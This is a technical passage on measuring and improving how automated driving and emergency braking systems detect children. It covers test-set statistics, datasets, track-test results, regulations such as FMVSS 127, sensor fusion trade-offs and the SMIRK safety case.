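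Any such metric also needs a rule for deciding who is in danger. A common one is time to collision, the time until two road users meet if both keep their present speed and direction. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, tested this rule on simulated accident scenes. It identified only 2.9% of the pedestrians labelled as critical, so a safety metric based on it would leave out almost all of them. The rule missed them because people on foot can change direction at any moment.

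Their own rule counts a pedestrian as critical if, moving at 2.8 metres per second (about 10 km/h), they could reach somewhere the car could also be. It identified only 45% of the critical pedestrians, even though the labels came partly from a similar calculation, which probably favoured it. Of the pedestrians it flagged, 96% were critical. The rule has one clear advantage over *EPSM*, where the danger zone around a pedestrian grows with their current speed. *EPSM* gives a child standing still at the kerb a zone of zero size, although she may be about to run.

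Kaul and colleagues come closest to scoring a whole approach. For each missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake at every moment of the miss, and keep the highest value. For an object that isn't moving, the required braking is

a = v² ÷ (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is approaching a child who is standing in the road. If the detector misses her until she is 30 metres away, the score is 3.7 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. If it misses her until 15 metres, the score is 8.9, close to the limit of the tyres. If the detector finds her at 60 metres, the score is only 1.7, which is gentle braking.

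On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. This partly supports the objection that ordinary scores overstate the danger, since most errors would have required little or no emergency action. The remaining 7% to 35% need examining, but an ordinary miss rate doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Kaul and colleagues present their metrics as a way to find such cases, not as a substitute for tests in which the car responds to its own errors.

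None of these metrics reports children separately, so a safety-weighted average can hide a gap between children and adults just as an ordinary one can. If the data included age labels, the braking score could show whether detectors find children later than adults on the same streets, and how much harder the car then has to brake.

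## Targeted test sets and track tests

A carmaker can measure how often its detector misses small children by building a targeted test set, a collection of one kind of case, instead of working it out from a general benchmark. A track test is the equivalent for a whole car, including its brakes, with a mannequin in place of the child.

### Building a test set around one hazard

Suppose a company worries about small children standing between parked cars. "Small children" is too vague to test, so its engineers define the hazard as a child between 85 centimetres and 1.2 metres tall, at least half visible, at the edge of a street where the car drives at 50 km/h. With the half-second delay and braking assumed earlier, the car needs 21 metres to stop, so a detection counts only if the car is still farther away than that. Each test case is therefore one approach to one child rather than one image.

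The engineers next specify the attributes that could make the child harder to find: her height, distance and posture, how much of her is hidden, and the light. Each attribute needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way, which can be difficult to write. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026), annotators independently labelled the same 102 photographs of wheelchairs. They agreed perfectly on whether someone was sitting in the chair (Cohen's kappa 1.00), but barely more than chance would predict on whether something hid the chair partly, heavily or not at all (kappa 0.05). A company that sorted its test cases by occlusion labels this unreliable would learn almost nothing about how occlusion affects detection. It could instead stage the scenes and measure how much of the child the parked car hides.

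The collection also needs approaches on the same streets with no child present. Without them, a detector that reports a person beside every parked car would pass.

Two photographs of the same child taken a second apart are nearly identical, so setting aside individual images is not enough to keep test cases out of training. Ahmed and colleagues trained their models on 4,362 other images and kept their own 467 for evaluation. They also grouped photographs that came from the same uploader or burst of shots, or that looked almost identical, and kept each group entirely within either the model-selection set or the final test set. Rasch and Pai (2026) divided *MicroVision*, their dataset of street images from Gothenburg, by scene for the same reason.

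Finally, the company sets the pass mark, the confidence threshold and the permitted number of false alarms before anyone runs the detector. If engineers study the failures, adjust the detector and retest it on the same cases, the test set gradually becomes training data. Repeated attempts are a problem even with fresh cases. If the company tests ten versions that ought to fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

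### How many children are enough?

A detector with a miss rate of p finds all of n children with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the cases are independent. If it did find all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no misses in 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. If the company permits a few misses, it needs more cases to support the same claim:

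| Misses allowed | Cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The smallest test is the cheapest but also the most likely to fail a good detector. A detector that misses 0.5% of children, half the limit, would pass a test of 299 cases with no misses allowed only 22% of the time. Even one that misses 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. A company that expects its detector to be good but not perfect should therefore collect more cases and decide beforehand how many misses to allow.

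Using several images of each child makes a test look larger than it is. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases as

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of images per child and ρ is the correlation between misses of the same child. Take 300 images of 30 children, ten of each, with a correlation of 0.8. They are worth about 37 independent cases, and with no misses the upper bound is about 8%, not 1%.

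Combining attributes is what makes the numbers explode. Suppose the engineers choose three heights, three distances, four postures, three degrees of occlusion and three kinds of light. That makes

3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 324 combinations

Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of them would take about 97,000 children. Testing each with four kinds of clothing would raise this to nearly 390,000. The largest comparison of children and adults described earlier, by Li and colleagues, included 591 children.

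The company can use fewer cases if it aims for 300 per pair of values instead of 300 per full combination. If it spreads 3,600 cases evenly over the 324 combinations, each pair, such as "crouching" and "at night", gets at least 300. But each full combination gets only about 11, and a detector could find all 11 and still have a true miss rate as high as 24%. The company then has to judge which combinations are dangerous enough to need their own 300 cases. Those probably include a toddler crouching beside a car at dusk, but not a tall child standing in full daylight.

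### The datasets that exist

Public datasets fall far short of these numbers. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2022) introduced BGVP, a set of 2,000 web images with 5,932 labelled people, including 1,646 children, 815 older people and 942 people with a wheelchair, cane or other mobility aid. In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Aly and ElAarag (2026) described it as the only public dataset they knew of that labels all three groups.

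BGVP is useful for training, but it has several weaknesses as a test of detection on roads. Its "children" are aged 1 to 16, so toddlers are grouped with teenagers as tall as adults. Its "older" people are those who looked 50 or over to the first author. Sharma and colleagues also left background people unlabelled if they were too small to classify by eye. This was sensible, because wrong labels would have made the training data less accurate, but it removes many of the small figures that detectors are most likely to miss.

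Only 196 of the images are for testing. If they contain their share of the children, that is about 160, and a detector that found every one would have an upper bound of just under 2% on its miss rate. Current detectors miss far more than that. The best one that Aly and ElAarag trained, a version of YOLOv12, found about 74% of the labelled people, though it may have detected some of the rest and put them in the wrong group. They used this figure to simulate a traffic light that gives slow pedestrians more time, treating each video frame as a separate chance of detection. As with a child in front of a car, misses in successive frames are not independent, so the simulation probably overstates the system's reliability.

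*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) describes a dataset of more than 28,000 video frames of people with mobility aids, all from three recordings of one car park in Montreal on a single day. The people are graduate students who don't normally use mobility aids, and they shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. For estimating a miss rate, the dataset is therefore closer to a handful of independent cases than to 28,000. One of the recordings also supplied both training and test frames. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that an older dataset has over 17,000 images of people with mobility aids, but that all were taken indoors, in places such as hospitals.

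These collections have no separate category for children in wheelchairs. BGVP includes them in its disability class but does not record age. Ahmed and colleagues discarded 116 candidate photographs because they showed children.

### Filming children and simulating them

Those 116 photographs illustrate a conflict between privacy and safety, because researchers are most reluctant to photograph the people whom detectors miss most often.

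When filming in public, Rasch and Pai carried a visible sign with contact details so that anyone could ask them to remove a recording, and they blurred faces and number plates before releasing the images. A Swedish ethics authority approved the plan. They argue that asking every passer-by for consent would be impractical and might make people behave less naturally.

Blurring the faces had little effect on detection. Their YOLO11 detector's average precision, a score that combines hits and false alarms, was 0.690 on the original images and 0.687 on the blurred ones. But two-thirds of the labelled objects were small, so many of the faces covered few pixels even before blurring. Blurring would matter more for a system that detects eye contact, like the one Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues tested with a head-turning dummy.

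A sign does little to inform a four-year-old, however, and she can't consent for herself. A company could recruit families and film the children from a parked car on a closed street. The parents could then give consent, and the company would know each child's exact height and distance. But filming 300 children would mean recruiting many families, and children who know they are being filmed may not crouch behind a bumper as they would at home.

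Synthetic images avoid both problems. A simulator can put a toddler in front of a moving car at dusk, then repeat the scene with only her height changed, as Pathiraja and colleagues did with different body sizes. Such tests are good for finding out which attribute causes a miss, but they give poor estimates of how often a detector misses real children, because the result depends on how closely the simulated children resemble real ones. Liu and colleagues observe that simulated data often lacks the complexity and diversity of real places. The number of different digital children also matters, since a thousand images may show only the same three.

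A company could therefore test all 324 combinations in a simulator and then use its real cases on those where the detector does worst. It should also recreate some of the real scenes in the simulator. If the detector's miss rates differ greatly between the real and simulated scenes, the company may have chosen the wrong combinations.

### Children on the test track

In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, tested four popular saloon cars on a closed course in California. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) became widely known for two figures. At 20 mph, the cars avoided an adult target in 40% of runs but hit a child target in 89%. The individual results were:

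| Car (2019 model) | Adult avoided | Child avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| All four | 8 of 20 | 2 of 19 |

The adult target walked across an open road, whereas the child target came out from between two parked cars. The child target was also shorter, at 114 centimetres. Because AAA changed both the scenario and the target, we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference was due to the target being a child.

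The gap also comes almost entirely from one car, the Camry. The other three avoided the adult in 3 of 15 runs and the child in 2 of 15. The Camry stopped for the adult every time but did not warn or brake for the child. Its owner's manual lists people who run out from behind a vehicle among those the car may not detect, which suggests that the parked cars were a more likely cause of the failure than the child's size.

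The child test was hard but possible to pass. The target came into view 1.5 to 2 seconds before impact. With the same delay and braking as before, a car travelling at 20 mph needs about 10 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking.

Canadian government tests come closer to separating the two effects. Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, in *Automatic Emergency Braking*, compared cars from model years up to 2022 with the limits in UN Regulation 152, which allows no contact with a pedestrian target at speeds up to 40 km/h and only reduced-speed impacts above that. The child target represented a seven-year-old:

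| Test | Cars | Cars that fell short at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Child in open view | 7 | 43% |
| Child behind an obstruction | 25 | 96% |
| Adult in open view, due to meet the first quarter of the car's front | 27 | 63% |
| Adult in open view, due to meet the last quarter | 27 | 44% |

Cars did about as well with a child in open view as with an adult, but far worse when something hid the child first. This suggests that the obstruction was also the main difficulty in AAA's test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the seven cars in the first row were all from 2019 or later, while the others went back to 2015. The regulation also doesn't require cars to pass the obstructed test, which is a Euro NCAP scenario. Anctil and colleagues applied the regulation's limits to it, and point out that many of the cars may not have been designed to meet them.

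These results come from tests of whole cars, most of which use radar as well as a camera, so they can't be compared with the miss rates of research detectors.

Cars have improved since AAA's tests, but not as much as regulators hoped. Anctil and colleagues found that the highest speed at which cars avoided a pedestrian target rose until the 2019 models and then varied from test to test. US government tests of 2025 models showed that automatic emergency braking systems still have trouble at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

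### What the official programmes require

In Euro NCAP's Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Child Obscured test, parked vehicles hide a child target before it crosses from the near side of the road. Until recently, Euro NCAP ran all its pedestrian tests in clean, simple surroundings. In 2026 it began adding "robustness layers", each of which changes one condition of an existing test. One layer adds clutter near the target, such as street furniture or other people.

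*From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, by Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, explains why this was needed. The group, which includes engineers from Toyota and Volvo, studied crashes in Germany and Sweden and advised Euro NCAP on the new layers. In the crashes they examined closely, there were almost always posts near the pedestrian, and in about half, something blocked the view just before the pedestrian stepped out. At a crossing in Stockholm, people sped up just before entering the road, which a typical test target does not do. At a crossing in Norway, many cut across diagonally.

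Petersson and colleagues also note that existing tests don't cover someone appearing from between vehicles on the opposite side of the road. This is what happened in Santa Monica. The 2026 layers change only one condition at a time, while a real street may combine clutter, low sun and a half-hidden child. Euro NCAP's next major update is due in 2029.

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also uses a child dummy that crosses the road in the tests that Tesla cited against the Dawn Project. IIHS president David Harkey said in 2024 that the institute's research had shown that pedestrian braking systems performed poorly in the dark (Carrier Management, 2024). In 2019, AAA had called the systems it tested "ineffective" at night.

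Carmakers can ignore IIHS and Euro NCAP ratings, but the US standard FMVSS 127 will be compulsory. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks will have to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph. The tests include a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction. NHTSA corrected an error in that scenario in November 2024.

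The compliance date for most manufacturers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The change is only a proposal, although the headline of FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* presents it as final. NHTSA says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, so some cars might fail the standard and be barred from sale. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. An industry lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025.

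### Tuning cars to the test

Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues warn that carmakers can overfit their systems to known tests. The warning applies especially to child detection, because the standard child target is always a seven-year-old.

The tests are meant to encourage tuning that helps real children, such as making a car brake sooner for anyone who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. Adjusting the detector to the target's standard outfit helps nobody. A tester can check for this kind of tuning by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the clothes, and repeating the run.

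The amount of harmful tuning is hard to estimate. Petersson and colleagues cite studies in which driver-assistance systems prevented fewer collisions with pedestrians and cyclists than one might hope, and others in which performance fell as the test surroundings became more realistic. Tuning would produce this pattern, but so would an uncluttered test track without any tuning. A published test also isn't always easy to pass. Carmakers have known the requirements of FMVSS 127 since 2024, and NHTSA doubts that all new cars can meet them by 2029.

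Undisclosed scenarios would make it harder to tune a car to the test, but a legal standard can't rely on them. US carmakers certify their own cars, so they must be able to run the test themselves. A rating programme could instead publish the full range of conditions and draw a few at random on the day of the test. Suppose there are 20 variants of the hidden-child test and a car fails five of them. If the testers draw three variants, they have a 60% chance of including at least one of those five, and if they draw six, the chance is 87%. The carmaker's safest course is then to make the car work across the whole range.

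Random draws would be unfair if one car was tested with a toddler dummy at dusk and another with a ten-year-old dummy at noon. The programme could avoid this by making one draw each year, using it for every car and publishing it only after the last test.

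## Changes to training, sensors and system design

A carmaker whose detector misses children can retrain the detector, add another kind of sensor or change how the car responds to what it detects. Retraining mainly addresses recognition failures. A second sensor can also reveal objects outside the trained classes, and slower driving helps even when a van hides a child from every sensor. Few studies have measured how well any of these changes protects children in front of a moving car.

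### Retraining the detector

Collecting new pictures of children is expensive, so engineers may instead reweight the ones they have, counting each child several times in training. If 2.9% of the people are children, as in the test images of Li and colleagues, counting each one ten times raises their share to about 23%. The nearest available result comes from a different task, estimating people's ages. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* reports that when a model was shown children ten times as often, it got worse on adults faster than it improved on children. The developers instead paired a general model with one specialised in children, which takes extra computing time.

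Reweighting might harm a pedestrian detector less, because adults and children share the label "person" and the detector doesn't have to tell them apart. Engineers would still need separate scores for adults and children to find out. The same developers once thought that training on children alone was making their model worse, until they noticed that their software was scoring it on people of all ages.

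Another option is to fine-tune a detector on a small dataset in which children are common. In April 2026, Aly and ElAarag fine-tuned five detectors on BGVP, the set of web photographs of children, older people and people with mobility aids. YOLOv12 had the highest mean average precision, 0.756, only slightly above the 0.746 of the much older YOLOv5. Aly and ElAarag give no scores from before fine-tuning and none for other adults, so we can't tell whether the gap between children and adults narrowed.

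The BGVP photographs only partly resemble what a car's camera records. Most show traffic situations, according to Sharma and colleagues. But photographers tend to make their subject large and clear, and a child in a car's camera image may be only 20 pixels tall. Aly and ElAarag built their system for crossing signals, not cars. In simulation, it cut the share of pedestrians still in the road when the signal ended from 9.10% to 2.60%, but none of these pedestrians were children.

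Engineers can also paste cut-out images of children into street scenes or generate children in a simulator. Both methods give exact control over height, posture and position. But the detector may learn to recognise pasted edges or artificial-looking skin, which real children don't have.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, trained a detector entirely on generated figures for SMIRK, a demonstration braking system that runs only in a simulator. The training images showed three adults, and the final test used a woman, a construction worker and a boy, none of whom appeared in the training images. The detector missed the boy in 6.1% of images and each adult in about 0.1%. About 98% of the misses of the boy occurred beyond 80 metres, where a 1-metre child would be 11 pixels tall. Closer than that, the detector missed him in less than 1% of images, although it was trained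 only on adults. This fits the view that pixel height is the main problem, at least for one upright boy in clear daylight.

Doubling the image resolution in both width and height makes a 50-pixel child 100 pixels tall. In the earlier experiment with different image sizes, larger images greatly reduced misses. But the detector then has four times as many pixels to process. If this cuts its speed from 30 images a second to 7.5, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.9 metres between images instead of 0.5. Processing only the road ahead at full resolution takes less computation, but risks missing a child who runs in from the side.

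**Self-training.** Engineers can run a detector on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, treat its detections as correct labels, and train a new version on them. Kogure, Watabe and colleagues built a collection of about 3.5 million images and 9.7 million boxes this way in *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users* (2021). Misses fell by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people. In the group's 2022 study, described earlier, children gained far more than adults. Self-training therefore seems to help everyone, but the two studies differ on whether it helps children most.

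Self-training saves the cost of annotators, but the old detector produces the new labels, so they repeat its mistakes. If it misses a child in an unlabelled photograph, the next version is trained to treat that child as background. Engineers could reduce this effect by turning boxes with middling scores into ignore regions, which are left out of the training loss.

### What thermal cameras, radar and lidar detect

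Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they work in the dark. They could also help detectors tell mannequins from people, because mannequins are usually no warmer than their surroundings. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared light these cameras use, so they would not pick up a mannequin in a shop window or a woman behind the glass of a bus shelter.

Thermal cameras work less well in warm weather. Arbez and colleagues recorded scenes at 3.7 to 30°C and note that people stand out less as the air approaches body temperature. Their thermal images also had half the width and height of the matching colour images, which makes small bodies especially hard to detect.

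*LTV-YOLO*, from January 2026, reports a mean average precision of 91% for a thermal detector designed for young pedestrians, compared with 81.2% to 84.8% for four rivals. All five used the same thermal images, so the comparison doesn't show whether thermal cameras find children better than colour cameras. The researchers could have tested this, because their car also carried a synchronised colour camera.

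The test data resemble road use in that the camera was on a vehicle and some scenes were in snow. But half the people were children by design, and the paper mentions only snowfall and daylight scenes, although darkness is the main reason to want a thermal camera. The paper also gives only a combined score for children and adults. For use in a car, the researchers propose shrinking each image from 640 to 140 pixels wide. With their lens, a 1-metre child at 50 metres would shrink from about 30 pixels tall to 7. They found the detector's confidence stayed fairly stable, but they checked this on only one video.

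**Radar** sends out radio waves and measures the distance and approach speed of whatever reflects them. It works in darkness and fog, and it can register a mattress or a child without needing an object class for either. A child's weaker reflection shortens the detection range only modestly, because the returning signal falls with the fourth power of distance. A child who reflects half as much as an adult can be detected at up to about 84% of the adult's maximum distance.

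Radar can miss a child beside a parked car, because the car can reflect tens of times as much of the signal as a person and radar often can't separate two objects that are close together. Many car radars also discard reflections from stationary objects, because bridges, signs and manhole covers reflect radio waves too. They may therefore discard the reflection from a child standing still in the road.

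**Lidar** measures the distance to many points, so it outlines objects much more finely than radar. But few points land on a small object far away. If a lidar measures one point every 0.2 degrees in each direction, the points are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. About 29 would land on an adult 1.75 metres tall and 50 centimetres wide, and only 10 on a child 1 metre tall and 30 centimetres wide. Software that discards small clusters as noise might discard the child. Lidar also can't measure anything behind a parked van, and heavy rain or fog weakens its signal.

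The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software combines it with the camera. Suppose the camera misses 26% of children and the radar misses 10%, and that their misses are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses 0.26 × 0.10 = 2.6% of children. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses 1 − 0.74 × 0.90 = 33%, which is worse than the camera alone. Many designs still require agreement because it removes most false alarms. In practice, the misses are partly correlated, because a small child beside a parked car is hard for both sensors to detect.

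### A radar-guided braking test

One way to soften this trade-off is to use radar to find an obstacle and the camera only to confirm that something is there. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes software that marks the part of the image where the radar located the object and looks for edges, which are sharp changes in brightness. If at least 2.5% of the pixels there lie on edges, the software counts the obstacle as real. This check doesn't need any classes or training, so it addresses both the specification failure behind a missed mattress and the recognition failure behind a missed child.

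The researchers tested the system on a golf cart at 20 to 30 km/h. It braked in all 33 staged scenarios with a threat, including some where pedestrians emerged from behind parked vehicles. It also braked in all three scenarios where objects were beside the path but not in it. In ordinary surroundings, it braked in 29 of 33 drives, and the researchers found on review that a real obstacle was in the cart's path in each case.

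Zero misses in 33 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. At 30 km/h, the system also braked for any approaching obstacle it confirmed between 3 and 25 metres away, although a car with the half-second delay and brakes assumed earlier needs only about 9 metres to stop. Braking this early makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely.

The paper doesn't mention a child-sized target, but a child might do worse in the edge test because the software always checks an area 2.2 metres high, and a small child fills less of it. The software also rejected a solid object, a corrugated metal sheet 10.7 metres away, because it had edges on only 0.3% of the pixels. Akula and colleagues say the system's largest limitation is the alignment of radar and camera, since a small error can put the marked area in the wrong place.

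### The case for cameras alone

Tesla is the best-known advocate of camera-only driving. It stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in 2021. Elon Musk argues that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so cameras and a good enough neural network should work on roads designed for human sight. He also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which readings to use when they conflict. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's vision work, gave the example of cars slowing down unnecessarily because of radar returns from a bridge. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, which gives the company a huge supply of driving video for training.

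Disagreement between sensors can cause problems, as the golf cart's false braking illustrates. But it is also a sign that one of the sensors is probably wrong, and the software can slow the car until it has more data. A camera-only car that misses a child may have no sign that anything is wrong.

People can drive by sight, but that does not show that today's detectors do it well enough. The research detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 63% of the children that human annotators had found in nighttime images. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes of Teslas using FSD in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and cars with several sensors also crash. In Tempe, radar detected the woman early enough to avoid the crash, but the software did not respond soon enough.

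On balance, the evidence supports adding a second sensor, especially for emergency braking and for objects outside the trained classes. A fair test would drive the same car with the same software toward the same child-sized target, with the extra sensor on and then off. Nobody outside the companies seems to have published such a test.

### Lower thresholds and slower driving near children

A car could use a lower confidence threshold near schools, where children are more common. This would help when the detector finds a child but gives her a low score, though not when it produces no box at all.

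Akula and colleagues' results show what a lower threshold costs. They labelled 317 of the image areas picked out by radar, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without, and compared several edge thresholds. The first and last rows follow from their published precision and recall:

| Edge threshold | Obstacles missed (of 159) | Empty areas confirmed as obstacles (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 143 |
| 2.5% (used on the cart) | 1 | 80 |
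| 8% | 29 | 24 |
| 15% | 85 | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 8% to 2.5% finds another 17.6% of the obstacles but wrongly confirms another 35.4% of the empty areas. Suppose the car meets N empty areas for every real obstacle, and treat each wrong confirmation as a false braking. The lower threshold is then better if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false braking > 0.354 × N ÷ 0.176 ≈ 2N

Suppose a company judges that missing a child is 5,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. On an ordinary street, N might be 10,000, so the ratio would have to exceed 20,000 to justify the lower threshold, and the company should keep the higher one. Outside a school in the morning, N might be 500, so the ratio would have to exceed only 1,000, and the lower threshold is better. These values of N are invented, but any threshold implies a judgement about how much worse a missed child is than needless braking, even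 if the engineers don't write it down.

Poor light can increase false alarms. In the evening, only 27% of the areas that the golf cart's software confirmed at the 2.5% threshold contained an obstacle, because street lights and reflections also produce edges.

Slower driving remedies specification failures in the speed rules and gives the car more time to react after a late detection. A rule for when to slow down can rely on cues that are easier to identify than a half-hidden child, such as a row of parked cars, a school on the map and the time of day. At a slightly lower speed, the Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica would probably have stopped before reaching the girl.

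The time added by driving slowly depends on how widely the rule applies. Slowing for every gap that could hide a person nearly doubled the trip time in the simulation by Graubohm and colleagues. Driving at 20 km/h instead of 30 for 200 metres outside a school adds only 12 seconds. But a rule limited to schools would not cover children near playgrounds and on residential streets, so the car should also slow down when it detects children on the pavement. Lower speeds also make false braking less dangerous, so a company can combine them with a lower detection threshold.

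### Monitors for unfamiliar images

While the car is driving, a runtime monitor checks whether the camera's images resemble the training data. It is meant to catch cases that the specification left out. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. Because it learned to do this with the training images, it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared error between the original and rebuilt images is above 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake.

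The monitor's purpose was to stop SMIRK from braking for simple objects such as cubes and pyramids, and it did this well. In the final test, false positives within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23 in about 158,000 images. But misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. The results for the three human figures, each with about 67,500 images, show where the extra misses came from:

| Figure | Missed without the monitor | Missed with the monitor |
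|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 |

More than 90% of the extra misses were of the construction worker. The adults in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so his unfamiliar work clothes may have made him harder to detect. Every extra miss was within 50 metres. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of the images at that range, although its requirements allowed at most 7%. It passed because Borg and colleagues applied the limit to the combined miss rate for all three figures, which was 3.2%.

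A monitor that cancels braking can therefore turn a correct detection of an unusual person into a miss. SMIRK's designers chose this approach because the system assists a human driver, who can still brake if it misses someone but has no chance to counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. A robotaxi has no driver to brake after a miss, so it would be safer for the car to slow down when it encounters an unfamiliar image, even though this would cause some unnecessary delays. The anomaly scores described earlier for unknown objects could also be used to slow the car.

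### How a safety case connects requirements to tests

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for the part of SMIRK that recognises pedestrians. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 separate pieces of documentation. The argument runs from the whole system down to individual tests:

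1. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
2. The recognition component must therefore identify pedestrians when radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and reject objects unlike those in its training data.
3. Numerical limits make this testable. Besides the 7% limit on misses within 50 metres, the component may produce no more than one false positive per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
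4. The data must match the requirements. They have to include people 10 to 100 metres away, standing still or moving at up to 15 km/h, with a fair representation of ages and sexes.
5. Engineers who took no part in developing the detector test it on figures that the developers didn't use.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes.

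Because the full chain is published, outsiders can check it and find the problem with the construction worker. They can also find a second discrepancy. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian no more than once, but the results section uses a threshold of 97%. With the monitor on, SMIRK achieved 97.7%, which meets that threshold but falls short of the written requirement.

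The safety case covers only a simulated country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They also caution that simulated images are especially weak as examples of things that are not people. The only child simulated is a boy in jeans and a sweatshirt. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK could meet all of them and still fail to brake for a crawling toddler.
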